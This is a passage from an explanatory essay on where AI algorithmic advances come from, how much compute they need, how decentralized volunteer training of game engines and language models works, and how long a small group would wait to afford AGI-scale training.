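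In June 2023, a hobbyist known as kaiokendev proposed dividing every position by a scale factor s. With s = 4, position 8,000 gets the angles that belonged to position 2,000, which the model saw in training. Researchers at Meta had found the same method independently and published it within days. They extended LLaMA's context window to 32,768 tokens with at most 1,000 fine-tuning steps, and acknowledged kaiokendev's post as concurrent work.

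Dividing every position makes it harder for the model to tell neighbouring tokens apart, because they now differ by only a quarter of a radian in the fastest pair, down from one radian. Later that month another hobbyist, bloc97, posted a fix on Reddit's forum for people who run language models at home. It replaces the 10,000 in the formula with 10,000 × s^(d/(d−2)), or about 40,900 when s is 4. The fastest pair then keeps its speed, the slowest turns four times more slowly, and the others fall in between. This worked fairly well without any fine-tuning.

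Bloc97, whose real name is Bowen Peng, then wrote the YaRN paper with Jeffrey Quesnelle of Nous Research, an open AI group, and co-authors at EleutherAI and the University of Geneva. YaRN treats each pair according to how many turns it makes within the original context length:

θᵢ′ = (1 − γᵢ)θᵢ/s + γᵢθᵢ

Pairs that make more than 32 turns keep their speed (γ = 1), because the model uses them to tell nearby tokens apart. Those that make less than one turn slow down by the full factor s (γ = 0). For pairs in between, γ rises steadily from 0 to 1. The table shows how far, in radians, each method turns three of the pairs per token when s is 4.

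| Method | Fastest pair | Middle pair | Slowest pair |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original RoPE | 1 | 0.0100 | 0.000115 |
| Dividing positions | 0.25 | 0.0025 | 0.000029 |
| bloc97's first fix | 1 | 0.0049 | 0.000029 |
| YaRN | 1 | 0.0030 | 0.000029 |

YaRN also multiplies queries and keys by 0.1 ln(s) + 1, which sharpens the model's attention when there are more tokens to choose from. Peng and colleagues reported that YaRN needed a tenth as many fine-tuning tokens as earlier methods, and they used it to extend Llama 2's context window to 128,000 tokens.

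Large developers soon adopted YaRN. DeepSeek-V3 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 rely on it for long texts. Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on passages of up to 32,000 tokens, then used YaRN to extend that to 128,000. OpenAI used it in gpt-oss, the open-weight models it released in 2025, so at least one closed laboratory has adopted a method that began on a hobbyist forum. Speedrun entrants also used YaRN, and one record came from adjusting it during training.

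YaRN is also an advance in method. Anthropic's Claude could already read 100,000 tokens in May 2023, a month before kaiokendev's post, so long context was not new. Meta's paper shows that kaiokendev's method would have appeared within days anyway. The community has a stronger claim to the later refinements, which needed far less company support than Muon did. An individual could test them on a downloaded model in an afternoon, because Meta had already paid for the pretraining.

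### FlashAttention

University researchers have also produced methods that large developers adopted. Tri Dao and colleagues, mostly at Stanford, released FlashAttention in 2022. Ordinary attention compares every token with every other, so a text of 32,000 tokens produces about a billion scores in each attention head. The chip writes all of them to its main memory and reads them back, which takes longer than the arithmetic. FlashAttention processes the scores in small blocks that fit in the chip's fastest memory. It keeps a running maximum and total for each token, so it can combine the blocks into the same result as ordinary attention, up to rounding, without storing all the scores at once.

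Dao's group at Stanford also built on earlier work. NVIDIA researchers had published the running calculation in 2018, and Google researchers had used a similar approach to save memory in 2021. The Stanford group's main contribution was to organize the computation around the chip's memory so that it ran faster as well as using less memory.

FlashAttention is a method advance that comes close to a capability advance. It allowed transformers to beat chance for the first time on Path-X, a visual puzzle presented as a sequence of 16,000 pixels, but another type of network had already done much better on it. Its larger effect has been to make long texts practical for everyone who trains or runs a transformer. It also helps with QK-Clip, Moonshot's fix for Muon. QK-Clip requires the highest attention score in each head, and the Motif 3 team gets it with almost no overhead from the running maximum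 that FlashAttention already keeps.

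## How much computing power a discovery needs

Muon came from a public contest and FlashAttention from a university, but two successes don't show how often a small group can run the experiments needed to develop a new method. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimated the compute used to develop a much wider set of methods. Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wanted to know whether governments could slow AI progress by limiting researchers' compute.

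### The compute behind 36 methods

Barnett listed 36 pretraining methods used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, including those carried over from earlier models in each family. For each method, Barnett read the paper that introduced it, added up the compute for every model trained in its experiments, and recorded the combined speed of the hardware used. Hardware speed was included because some methods need many chips but little work from each. For example, a new way to split a model across chips doesn't change the mathematical result, so researchers can test it in a few steps without training a whole model. Nine of the 36 methods needed a negligible number of operations.

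The table gives some examples, with hardware speed converted to an equivalent number of NVIDIA H100 processors.

| Method | Origin | FLOP in experiments | Hardware, in H100s |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Byte-pair encoding (splits text into tokens) | Academic | 9.0 × 10¹⁸ | 0.02 |
| Transformer | Industry | 4.0 × 10¹⁹ | 0.08 |
| FlashAttention | Academic | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 2.5 |
| PTD-P (splits a model across many chips) | Industry | negligible | 479 |
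| Chinchilla (balances model size and data) | Industry | 1.1 × 10²³ | – |
| Multi-token prediction | Industry | 3.9 × 10²³ | – |

About half of the methods needed no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019, roughly 2 × 10²¹ FLOP. Eight H100s running at 40% of their top speed can perform that much computation in about a week, for $2,800 at $2 per chip-hour. Barnett found that a limit of eight H100s would also have allowed about half of the methods.

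Thirteen of the 36 methods, a little over a third, clearly fit within both limits that a small group faces. They include the transformer, the AdamW optimizer and rotary position encoding, which are among the most important on the list. The study's full table gives the hardware for only 23 of the 36, and it leaves out the hardware for most of the methods that needed the most computing power.

Excluding methods with negligible compute, the operations per paper grew 2.53-fold a year (95% confidence interval 1.86 to 3.38), and hardware speed grew 2.14-fold. Chips deliver only about 1.3 times as many operations per dollar each year, so the cost of the experiments roughly doubled annually. If these trends continue to 2028, the median method will take 10²⁴ FLOP, which would cost around $1.4 million and take eight H100s ten years to supply. The median hardware will match about 1,000 H100s.

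The trend reflects how much compute researchers used, which may be more than they needed. Barnett found that researchers with faster hardware also used more operations, and expects that those with less compute would run smaller experiments and stop unpromising ones sooner.

### Who made the affordable discoveries

Companies developed 29 of the 36 methods and academics developed seven. Barnett's table attributes none to volunteers.

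Compute explains part of this imbalance. Academics developed five of the 13 methods that clearly fit within both limits, but only two of the other 23. Even so, companies produced most of the 13. Google's researchers trained every model in the original transformer paper on one machine that many universities could have bought. Its eight graphics processors together had less than a tenth of the speed of a single H100.

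Companies may employ more of the people likely to have such ideas. They also run into some problems first. Nine of the methods help developers train across many chips, and companies developed eight of those methods. Someone with one graphics card has little reason to work on that problem and no way to test a solution.

The way Barnett chose the methods also favours companies. Developers tend to cite their own work, and five of the 17 methods listed for DeepSeek-V3 came from DeepSeek. The table credits a September 2023 Meta paper with raising the base frequency in rotary position encoding, but the hobbyist bloc97 had posted a version of that idea in June. The table also omits YaRN, although DeepSeek-V3 uses it. Correcting for both would raise the community's share slightly, but companies would still be far ahead.

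### What the estimates leave out

Barnett counted only published experiments, so each discovery took more compute than Barnett estimated. In Ai2's records for Olmo 3, final training runs used only 18% of the compute. If published experiments were also 18% of the compute behind each method, the real totals would be five to six times Barnett's estimates. Even then, 15 of the 36 methods would have needed no more compute than GPT-2's training, so the main finding would still hold.

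Barnett's figures also leave out validation at scale, which is a more serious omission. The paper that introduces a method often tests it only on small models, and other groups then use far more computing power to find out whether it works on large ones, as Moonshot did with Muon. The figures are therefore closer to the computing power needed to find a promising idea than to the amount needed to confirm that it works.

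The study also can't include methods that closed laboratories keep secret. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses figures that OpenAI published for 13 of its base models. The models' loss on a fixed set of text from OpenAI's own codebase has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. New methods, better data and more compute could each have contributed, and outsiders can't tell how much each did. If new methods caused much of the acceleration, a list compiled from open models is missing some of the most important recent ones.

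Finally, Barnett left out everything after pretraining, including reinforcement learning. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities. Gains like these come from post-training, where small groups may do relatively well because they can start from somebody else's base model. The corrections to GRPO took far less compute than pretraining a large model.

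### Methods that save more as models grow

A method may look unimpressive in a small experiment and still save a great deal of compute in a large one. A model's loss, measured above the lowest level it could reach, usually falls as a power of the training compute C. If the loss is aC^(−α) with an old method and bC^(−β) with a new one, the new method needs f(C) times less compute, where

f(C) = (a/b)^(1/β) C^(1 − α/β)

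When the exponents α and β are equal, a method reduces the compute needed by the same factor at every scale. If α is 0.075 and β is 0.1, that factor grows with the fourth root of compute. A method that halves the compute a volunteer needs would then reduce it by a factor of 20 for a company with 10,000 times as much compute.

Hans Gundlach and colleagues, mostly at MIT, looked for this effect in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They removed modern features from a small transformer one at a time and measured how much more compute it needed. Most features saved less than a factor of two. Together, all the changes they tested, including the switch from LSTMs, an older type of network, to transformers, reduced the compute needed 7.9-fold. Multiplying the separate savings gives 21.7-fold, so the improvements partly overlapped.

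They then trained models of different sizes to see whether the savings grew with scale. A transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than an LSTM to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. They extrapolated these results to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, and estimated that the switch to transformers cut the compute needed 352-fold. Chinchilla's better balance of model size and data cut it another 3.7-fold, and all other improvements combined cut it 2.6-fold.

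These figures multiply to about 3,360. The two changes that depend on scale account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. With very little compute, all the improvements together give less than a 100-fold gain, even with generous allowances for better data and other changes the team didn't test. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that large developers have gained much more from new methods than small ones have, and that small experiments may not reveal which methods matter most.

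The size of the effect is uncertain. The transformers had at most 29 million parameters, so the 352-fold figure is a very long extrapolation. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) had fitted statistical models to hundreds of published results and found that changes in the exponents contributed negligibly. Gundlach's team varied one thing at a time, so their evidence for a difference between LSTMs and transformers is more convincing, but it doesn't establish how far that difference keeps growing.

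*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts the finding but suggests that new methods may have favoured large models because developers were building larger models. People with fewer resources might have found more methods that work well with little compute. If so, the past advantage of large developers is a weaker guide to what an open community could discover.

The transformer's advantage grew with scale, but it was already large in the smallest tests, and Google's researchers noticed it with very little compute. Chinchilla's rule is a better example of a discovery that a small group's experiments would miss, because an earlier rule, from a 2020 paper by Jared Kaplan and others, worked about as well in the range that paper had tested. The two rules diverged only in larger models. Later researchers traced the earlier rule's error partly to the small size of Kaplan's models,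 and partly to how the team counted parameters and set the learning rate. Chinchilla's experiments took about 10²³ FLOP, which would take eight H100s more than a year.

Other improvements may help small models more than large ones. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026), Patel and Han trained small models with combinations of public datasets and training recipes from 2019 to 2025. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, newer data reduced the compute needed 12-fold, and newer recipes reduced it 3.7-fold. Anyone with a few chips can test a way of filtering text, so data filtering is a promising field for small groups. But Patel and Han warn that large models may benefit less from careful filtering, because they need more text and have room to learn from poorer text. They also think new model designs were most valuable for making very large training runs possible, which small experiments can't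 measure.

### Research compute and final training runs

A common estimate is that developers use about 80% of their model-building compute for experiments and 20% for final training. Ai2's share for experiments was similar for Olmo 3, at 82%, but Ai2 is much smaller than the leading laboratories, whose share could be quite different.

Large companies can also run many small experiments. Based on the power capacity of OpenAI's data centres, Epoch AI estimates that the company has computing power equivalent to about 1.7 million H100s. If it used a tenth of that for research, it could run around 21,000 experiments at once on eight chips each. Large companies therefore also benefit when discoveries need little computing power, as many do, though they still have to choose the right experiments.

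On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Outside estimates of their training compute had typically been too high. Kaplan credited algorithmic progress with most of the recent growth in capabilities, but called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

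The total includes reinforcement learning, according to a clarification cited in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). A reply there points out that the word "most" does not rule out that Anthropic's strongest models, such as Mythos and Fable, used more.

Kaplan's two statements are compatible if much of the compute goes into finding better algorithms. At $2 per H100-hour, with the chips running at 40% of top speed, 10²⁶ FLOP would cost around $140 million. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. That total includes the cost of serving customers, so we can't tell from it how much went to research, but a final training run could be a small part of what it costs to build a frontier model.

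backslashN worries that the low totals undermine proposals for international agreements that monitor only the largest computing clusters. If Anthropic's methods leaked, a developer with much less money could use them to train a strong model. But 10²⁶ FLOP would take eight H100s about a thousand years, so even a tenth of it is far beyond a volunteer's own hardware. Some of Anthropic's methods may also save less at smaller scales.

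### What AI agents change

If small groups mainly lacked skilled people, AI agents could help them a great deal. Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch agent, which tunes a model's training code, is an early test. Fortune reports that about 20 of the agent's 700 changes improved training. gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026) explains that the agent worked on a 12-layer model and that the changes also helped a 24-layer one. The changes cut the time needed to match GPT-2 by about 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

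With 700 attempts, some changes will look good by luck, but the result on the larger model shows that at least part of the improvement was real. That model was still tiny by current standards, though, and doubling the number of layers tests only a small increase in scale. Many of the changes also adjusted settings in one person's code, so a company that had already tuned its own code might gain little from them.

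More agents also need more compute to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which progress is proportional to

(labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Labour here includes work by people and AI. If agents gave a small group ten times as much labour but its compute stayed the same, it would progress about 3.5 times as fast. A laboratory with the same labour and 10,000 times the compute would progress 63 times as fast. The exponents are rough guesses, and the model treats all progress as interchangeable, so it can't predict who will have a particular idea. It suggests that agents will help a small group most with ideas that need little compute to test.

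A small group can also have its agents test each idea at several sizes and estimate how the saving changes with size. In the example with the fourth root, extrapolating to a million times as much compute multiplies the saving by 32. If the estimated exponent is off by 25%, the true multiplier could be anywhere from 13 to 75. Small experiments can therefore identify good candidates for a large run, but somebody still has to pay for that run to find out which ones work.

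## Training large models with pooled computers

A community can try to split a large training run among many people's computers instead of paying for it. Volunteers have trained game-playing programs this way for years, and since 2024 several small companies have organized similar projects for language models.

### Volunteer game engines

In December 2017, DeepMind described AlphaZero, a program that learned chess, Go and shogi by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning. AlphaZero uses the network to search ahead for better moves. Training adjusts the network to predict the search's choices and the results of the games. DeepMind used 5,000 specialized chips to generate games and 64 newer ones to train the network.

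A month later, an open project called Leela Chess Zero set out to replace the 5,000 chips with volunteers' computers. Each computer downloads the latest network, plays games against itself and sends them to a central server, which trains the next network. At its first Top Chess Engine Championship, in April 2018, Leela won one of its 28 games, and only because its opponent crashed. In May 2019 it won the championship, beating Stockfish, the leading conventional engine, by 53.5 to 46.5.

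Leela began as a reproduction of AlphaZero, but its developers later improved the design. In 2022 they switched to a transformer, and the newer networks reportedly play at grandmaster strength without looking ahead. DeepMind never entered AlphaZero in computer chess tournaments, so nobody knows when Leela overtook it. But Leela may well have been the world's strongest chess program for parts of 2019 and 2020, which would be a capability advance. Stockfish, another open project that relies on volunteers, then added a small neural network and has since won every championship final between the two.

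In Go, the largest advance was in efficiency. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) introduced KataGo, which overtook ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reproduction of AlphaZero. KataGo used the equivalent of 1.4 years of computing on one graphics processor, compared with about 74 years for ELF OpenGo. It was also at least ten times as efficient as Leela Zero, the volunteer Go project from which Leela Chess Zero grew.

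KataGo saved computation partly by searching less on most moves. A network needs deep searches to learn good moves, but it also needs many games, because each game provides only one result for learning to estimate who is winning. AlphaZero searched 800 positions before every move. KataGo at first searched 600 on a quarter of its moves and 100 on the rest, an average of 225, so it could play 2.7 games with the computation needed for one game of full searches. Wu also trained the network to predict which player would own each point on the board at the end, so each game provided much more information than the result alone.

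Wu developed these methods on fewer than 30 processors from Jane Street, the trading firm where he worked. Volunteers took over the training in November 2020. The original run took 513 processor-days, and by 2022 the total had passed 15,000, according to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022). KataGo's training site lists 1,520 contributors and 106 million training games, but 15 people supplied 63% of those games. Only 62 people contributed in a recent week.

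Game-playing programs are well suited to training on volunteers' computers because they create their own training data by playing games, and each game is independent of the others. The networks are small enough to run on a home graphics card. If a computer drops out, the project loses only an unfinished game. Developers can easily measure progress by playing a new network against the old one. Nearly 99% of the chips used to train AlphaZero generated games, so volunteers could take over most of the work without their computers exchanging data with each other.

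### Why language models are harder

Pretraining a language model is different because the text already exists, so almost all the work goes into updating the parameters. Each computer needs the results of the others' updates. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes three resulting problems: limited memory, slow connections and unreliable machines.

Volunteers who generate games only run the network, which takes much less memory than training it. With AdamW at 32-bit precision, a computer stores each parameter, its gradient and two running averages, or 16 bytes per parameter. A model with 10 billion parameters therefore needs 160 gigabytes, not counting intermediate results, while the best gaming graphics cards have about 32 gigabytes.

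In ordinary training, the processors exchange gradients after every batch. Data centres do this over links of up to 3.2 terabits per second, while a typical home connection uploads about 60 megabits per second. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that over home connections, each exchange would take eight days for a model the size of DeepSeek-V3. With 235,000 exchanges, training would take about 5,000 years.

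Ordinary training also stops when a machine fails. Meta's training of Llama 3 405B had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, even in a professionally run data centre. Volunteers can switch off their computers at any time, and one slow computer would hold up all the others.

### How DiLoCo reduces communication

The best-known way to cope with slow connections came from Google DeepMind. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, let groups of processors train separately for hundreds of steps between exchanges. Each group, called a worker, starts a round with the same model θ and its own share of the data. It takes H ordinary training steps with AdamW, ending with its own version θᵢ. The k workers then average their changes:

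Δ = (1/k) Σ (θ − θᵢ)

A second optimizer, called the outer optimizer, uses this average to update the shared model, and every worker downloads the result for the next round.

Suppose a parameter starts at 1.0 and two workers change it to 0.6 and 0.8. They have lowered it by 0.4 and 0.2, so the average decrease, Δ, is 0.3. Subtracting Δ from 1.0 gives 0.7, the same result as averaging the two models. DiLoCo's outer optimizer also uses momentum, as Muon does. With no momentum and only one round, DiLoCo would be a model soup, the kind of merging described earlier. Returning to a shared model after each round probably helps keep the workers' versions similar enough to average.

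In the main experiment, eight workers each took 64,000 steps and exchanged their changes every 500 steps, or 128 times in total. The table compares the results for a model with 150 million parameters. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A perplexity of 15 means the model typically gives the correct token a probability of one in 15.

| Training method | Relative compute | Relative time | Perplexity |
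|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One worker | 1 | 1 | 16.23 |
| Eight workers, exchanging every step | 8 | 1 | 15.30 |
| Eight workers with DiLoCo | 8 | 1 | 15.02 |
| One worker, eight times as many steps | 8 | 8 | 14.72 |

DiLoCo did slightly better than exchanging gradients at every step, with 500 times less communication. But Douillard and colleagues tested it only on models with up to 400 million parameters, and adding workers soon stopped helping much. Going from eight workers to 64 used eight times as much compute but lowered perplexity only from 15.02 to 14.96.

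*Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) studied DiLoCo across a range of model sizes. Epoch AI estimates from its results that going from one worker to eight wastes about a third of the compute. If the waste kept growing at that rate, 10,000 workers would need six times as much compute as a single data centre to train an equally good model. That is a long extrapolation, but it suggests that a very large network of small contributors would use compute much less efficiently.

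Large companies can also use methods for training a model across distant computers, so better methods won't necessarily help volunteers catch up. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes community training over the internet from a company spreading a run across several of its own data centres. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes how a company could spread a 10-gigawatt run over a dozen sites.

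### Models pretrained over the internet

Four projects have used pooled computers to pretrain models with billions of parameters from scratch. The training compute in the table is estimated at about six operations per parameter for each token, two for the prediction and four for the update, except for Pluralis-8B, whose developers measured its compute.

| Model | Year | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP | Participants |
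|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6.0 × 10²² | 30 sponsors, up to 14 machines at once |
| Consilience | 2025 | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | Approved participants only |
| Covenant-72B | 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | At least 70, about 17 at once |
| Pluralis-8B | 2026 | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 3.1 × 10²² | 330 machines, up to 60 at once |

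*INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes how Prime Intellect organized the training of INTELLECT-1. Companies and individuals on three continents lent machines with eight H100s each. The machines trained for 100 steps, or 38 minutes, between exchanges of updates, and sent each number with 8 bits instead of 32. Together, these two measures meant they sent 400 times less data than in ordinary training. Across all three continents, the machines spent 83% of their time training and the rest communicating. Training could continue when a single machine failed, but when four of 12 disappeared at once, the team went back to an earlier saved copy of the model.

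*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a training run that compressed its exchanges much further. Each participant sent only the 64 largest changes from every block of 4,096. Each change took 14 bits, two for its value and 12 for its position, so a block shrank from 131,072 bits to 896, about 146-fold. Participants added most of what they didn't send to the next round's changes, so small changes could build up until they were large enough to send. The machines trained for 20 minutes between exchanges, and each exchange took 70 seconds, so they spent about 94% of the time training.

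Anyone with suitable hardware could join, so the project also had to guard against useless or dishonest work. A program tested some of the participants' updates on small samples of text to see whether they improved the model. The program penalized an update if it helped more with other text than with the text assigned to the participant, because the participant had probably copied someone else's work.

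Lidin and colleagues tested several models in the same way, using three multiple-choice tests on which guessing would score about 25%. ARC-Challenge contains school science questions, HellaSwag involves choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage, and MMLU covers academic and professional subjects.

| Model | Where it trained | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag | MMLU |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
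| INTELLECT-1 | Internet | 44.8% | 70.3% | 32.7% |
| Consilience | Internet | 31.1% | 63.7% | 24.2% |
| Covenant-72B | Internet | 56.8% | 80.6% | 67.1% |
| LLM360 K2, 65 billion | Data centre | 53.8% | 82.9% | 65.5% |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | Data centre | 57.4% | 84.3% | 65.6% |

Covenant-72B roughly matched Llama 2 after training on little more than half as many tokens, which is good evidence that training over the internet can work at this size. But Llama 2 came out in 2023, almost three years earlier, and much better models were available to download in 2026. The chat version of Covenant-72B scored 26.3% on MATH, while the smallest model DeepSeek distilled from R1, with 1.5 billion parameters, had scored 83.9% a year before. Part of that gap comes from later training, since DeepSeek's model was trained to reason at length and Covenant's developers left out reasoning examples.

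INTELLECT-1 was also far behind the leading models of its time. Epoch AI puts it about level with Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, which Alibaba had trained with a similar amount of compute. This suggests that INTELLECT-1 was weak mostly because it was trained with little compute, and that pooling the machines did relatively little harm.

These projects made advances in training over slow connections. Covenant AI developed its compression method with the Canadian research institute Mila. Bowen Peng and Jeffrey Quesnelle, who worked on YaRN, helped develop the optimizer that Consilience used. However, the resulting models had no capabilities that earlier models lacked.

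### Training on gaming cards

INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B relied on data-centre processors. Each Covenant participant needed at least eight NVIDIA B200s, which few individuals own. Pluralis-8B is closer to the idea of volunteers sharing their home computers. More than half of the contributed machines had RTX 4090 or RTX 5090 gaming cards.

Such cards are too small to train the whole model, so its developer, Pluralis Research, split the layers into seven stages. Each machine holds one stage, processes a piece of text and passes its results to a machine with the next stage. After the last stage, corrections travel back the same way. For a text of 4,096 tokens, the results passed between two stages would normally take up about 335 megabits at 16-bit precision and need nearly two seconds to send over a 200-megabit-per-second connection. Avraham and colleagues designed the model so that these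 results take up a hundredth of that space.

Several machines hold copies of each stage. To keep the copies' parameters from gradually drifting apart, the machines average a random 5% of them every 20 steps without pausing training. If a machine leaves, the others send its work to another machine holding the same stage. Over the 40-day run, machines joined 669 times and left 607 times.

Pluralis-8B trained almost as well as a comparison model in a data centre, at 63% of the efficiency of a cluster of H100s. Volunteers contributed a lot of computing power, but the run still depended on the company Pluralis, which ran 44 of the roughly 100 machines, including every copy of the first and last stages.

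### Pooled reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is easier to share among computers because generating attempts at a problem is much like generating games. Each computer can download a copy of the model, generate attempts and send back the text. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes how Prime Intellect used this approach to train a 32-billion-parameter model with the help of computers around the world. More than 800 machines took part, according to Epoch AI. The computers that generated attempts used four times as much compute as those that updated the model. The generating computers could use a copy a few steps out of date, so they didn't have to wait for every update.

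INTELLECT-2 started from QwQ-32B, a reasoning model that Alibaba had already trained. It shows that pooled computers can improve an existing model, but it is little evidence of whether they could have produced QwQ-32B. For the larger INTELLECT-3, Prime Intellect returned to training in one place.

### How far pooled training is from the frontier

10²⁶ FLOP is about 1,700 times the compute used to train INTELLECT-1 and about 210 times that used to train Covenant-72B. Some leading models used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, as Kaplan's figures for Claude imply, so the gap with those models is smaller.

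Epoch AI found that the compute used in the largest pooled training runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. If both trends continued from the end of 2025, pooled training would catch up in about five and a half years. But growth may already have slowed. Covenant-72B used eight times as much compute as INTELLECT-1, and its developers reported it 16 months after INTELLECT-1 finished training. That is just under fivefold a year, which would leave the gap with the frontier about the same. Two runs aren't enough to establish a trend, but they suggest that continued 20-fold growth is an optimistic assumption.

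Epoch AI thinks the main obstacle is collecting enough computers, because developers still have many ways to reduce communication between them. At the end of 2025, the network that trained Covenant-72B was the largest active one Epoch AI could find. It could perform 9 × 10¹⁷ useful operations a second, about 1/300 as many as a leading data centre.

Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, simulates how proteins move and reached 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second at its peak. A network that size could perform about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, 40 times the compute used to train Covenant-72B. Epoch AI's more optimistic comparison is with Bitcoin, whose miners have equipment worth about $30 billion. That much money could buy enough AI hardware for a training run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Folding@home is the better guide to what volunteers might give, since Bitcoin miners buy their equipment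 to make money.

At Pluralis-8B's rate of computation per machine, a frontier run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 135,000 home computers running continuously for 100 days, even if adding machines caused no loss of efficiency. People own that many gaming cards, but an organizer would have to persuade them to leave the cards running for months.

So far, an open project can get more compute from one rich donor than from pooled computers. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) announced that the foundation of NVIDIA chief executive Jensen Huang and his wife Lori had donated the computing power for Marin's largest model yet. The model uses 23 billion of its 535 billion parameters for each token, and Marin planned to train it on 18 trillion tokens by 1 December. Training would use about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is five times as much as Covenant-72B used and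 one-fortieth of 10²⁶ FLOP.

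## Whether a decentralized group could build AGI first

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual work. A decentralized group of volunteers is unlikely to pool enough computers for a frontier training run soon, but it might not need one to build AGI. It could discover an algorithm that needs little computing power, train a released near-frontier model a little further, or copy a laboratory that had already succeeded.

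### Three routes to AGI

Discovering an algorithm that needs little compute takes the most originality. The group would have to invent the method and show that it works before any better-funded developer did. Doing so would advance both methods and capabilities.

A group that starts from released weights gets most of its model's ability from the company that released them and has to develop only the last step itself. That step might be small. If a model can already do each part of a long job but makes too many mistakes to finish it, training it to be more reliable could be enough, and small groups have done that on a small scale. But for such a group to build AGI first, the released model must already be close to AGI, the last step must be cheap, and every large laboratory must have missed it, even though the laboratories can try the same ideas on stronger models.

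A decentralized group could get AGI by copying another developer's model, but it wouldn't be the first to build it. The group might download or steal the finished weights, train on the model's answers, or repeat the training. Pilz and colleagues add that methods spread when employees change companies. The time copying takes varies enormously. A group with the weights can use the model at once, while a group that must train its own has to wait until it can afford to.

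### How long a small group would wait

A simple model gives a rough idea of that wait. Suppose training AGI takes C operations with today's methods, and a group can afford B. If better methods divide the required compute by r each year, the group can afford AGI after t years, where

t = ln(C/B) / ln(r)

Two estimates of r are common. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses a factor of about 3, from the 2024 study *Algorithmic progress in language models*. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts 179 models on a single scale of capability and estimates a factor of about 6.

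To separate the effect of better methods from that of extra compute, Ho and colleagues looked at three generations of Meta's Llama models, each containing models of different sizes that share a training recipe. On average, multiplying compute by e (about 2.72) raised capability by 0.168 units. Leading models also improved by 0.297 units a year beyond what extra compute explained. Matching one year of that improvement through compute alone would take e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, times as much compute.

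The table applies both rates to an AGI that would take 10²⁶ FLOP with today's methods. Nobody knows the real figure, so 10²⁶ is only an illustration.

| What the group has | C/B | Years at r = 3 | Years at r = 6 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The compute used for Covenant-72B | 210 | 4.9 | 3.0 |
| Eight H100s for a year | 1,000 | 6.3 | 3.9 |
| One home computer for 100 days | 135,000 | 10.8 | 6.6 |

If AGI takes ten times as much compute, every wait is 2.1 years longer at the slower rate and 1.3 years longer at the faster one. Cheaper chips would shorten the waits slightly. If a dollar buys 1.3 times as much compute each year as it did the year before, the group with eight H100s waits 5.1 years at the slower rate or 3.4 years at the faster one.

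The uncertainty about r matters more. From the Llama generations, Ho and colleagues estimated anything from no improvement to a 50-fold improvement a year. At the 50-fold rate, the group with eight H100s would wait less than two years. Their method also assumes that progress is equally fast at every scale. If the most important methods save more compute in large runs, as the switch to transformers seems to have done, small groups will wait longer than the times in the table.

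Large laboratories use the same improvements, so they reach AGI earlier. A laboratory that can run L operations waits ln(C/L)/ln(r) years, and the small group gets there ln(L/B)/ln(r) years later. This gap does not depend on C, so a laboratory with a thousand times the group's compute is 6.3 or 3.9 years ahead, depending on r, however much compute AGI requires, provided that neither has enough today. Faster public progress shortens the gap, but the laboratory still gets there first.

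Laboratories also keep increasing their budgets. Suppose AGI needs 100 times the compute the laboratory can afford now, r is 3, and the laboratory's compute grows fivefold a year, as compute for frontier training runs has. The laboratory reaches AGI in 1.7 years, and a group whose compute stays at a thousandth of the laboratory's starting level reaches it almost nine years later.

This model covers groups that train from scratch with steadily improving public methods, so it leaves out sudden discoveries. If someone found a method that cut the compute needed to train AGI a thousandfold, the group with eight H100s could start training the next day.

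### The argument from the human brain

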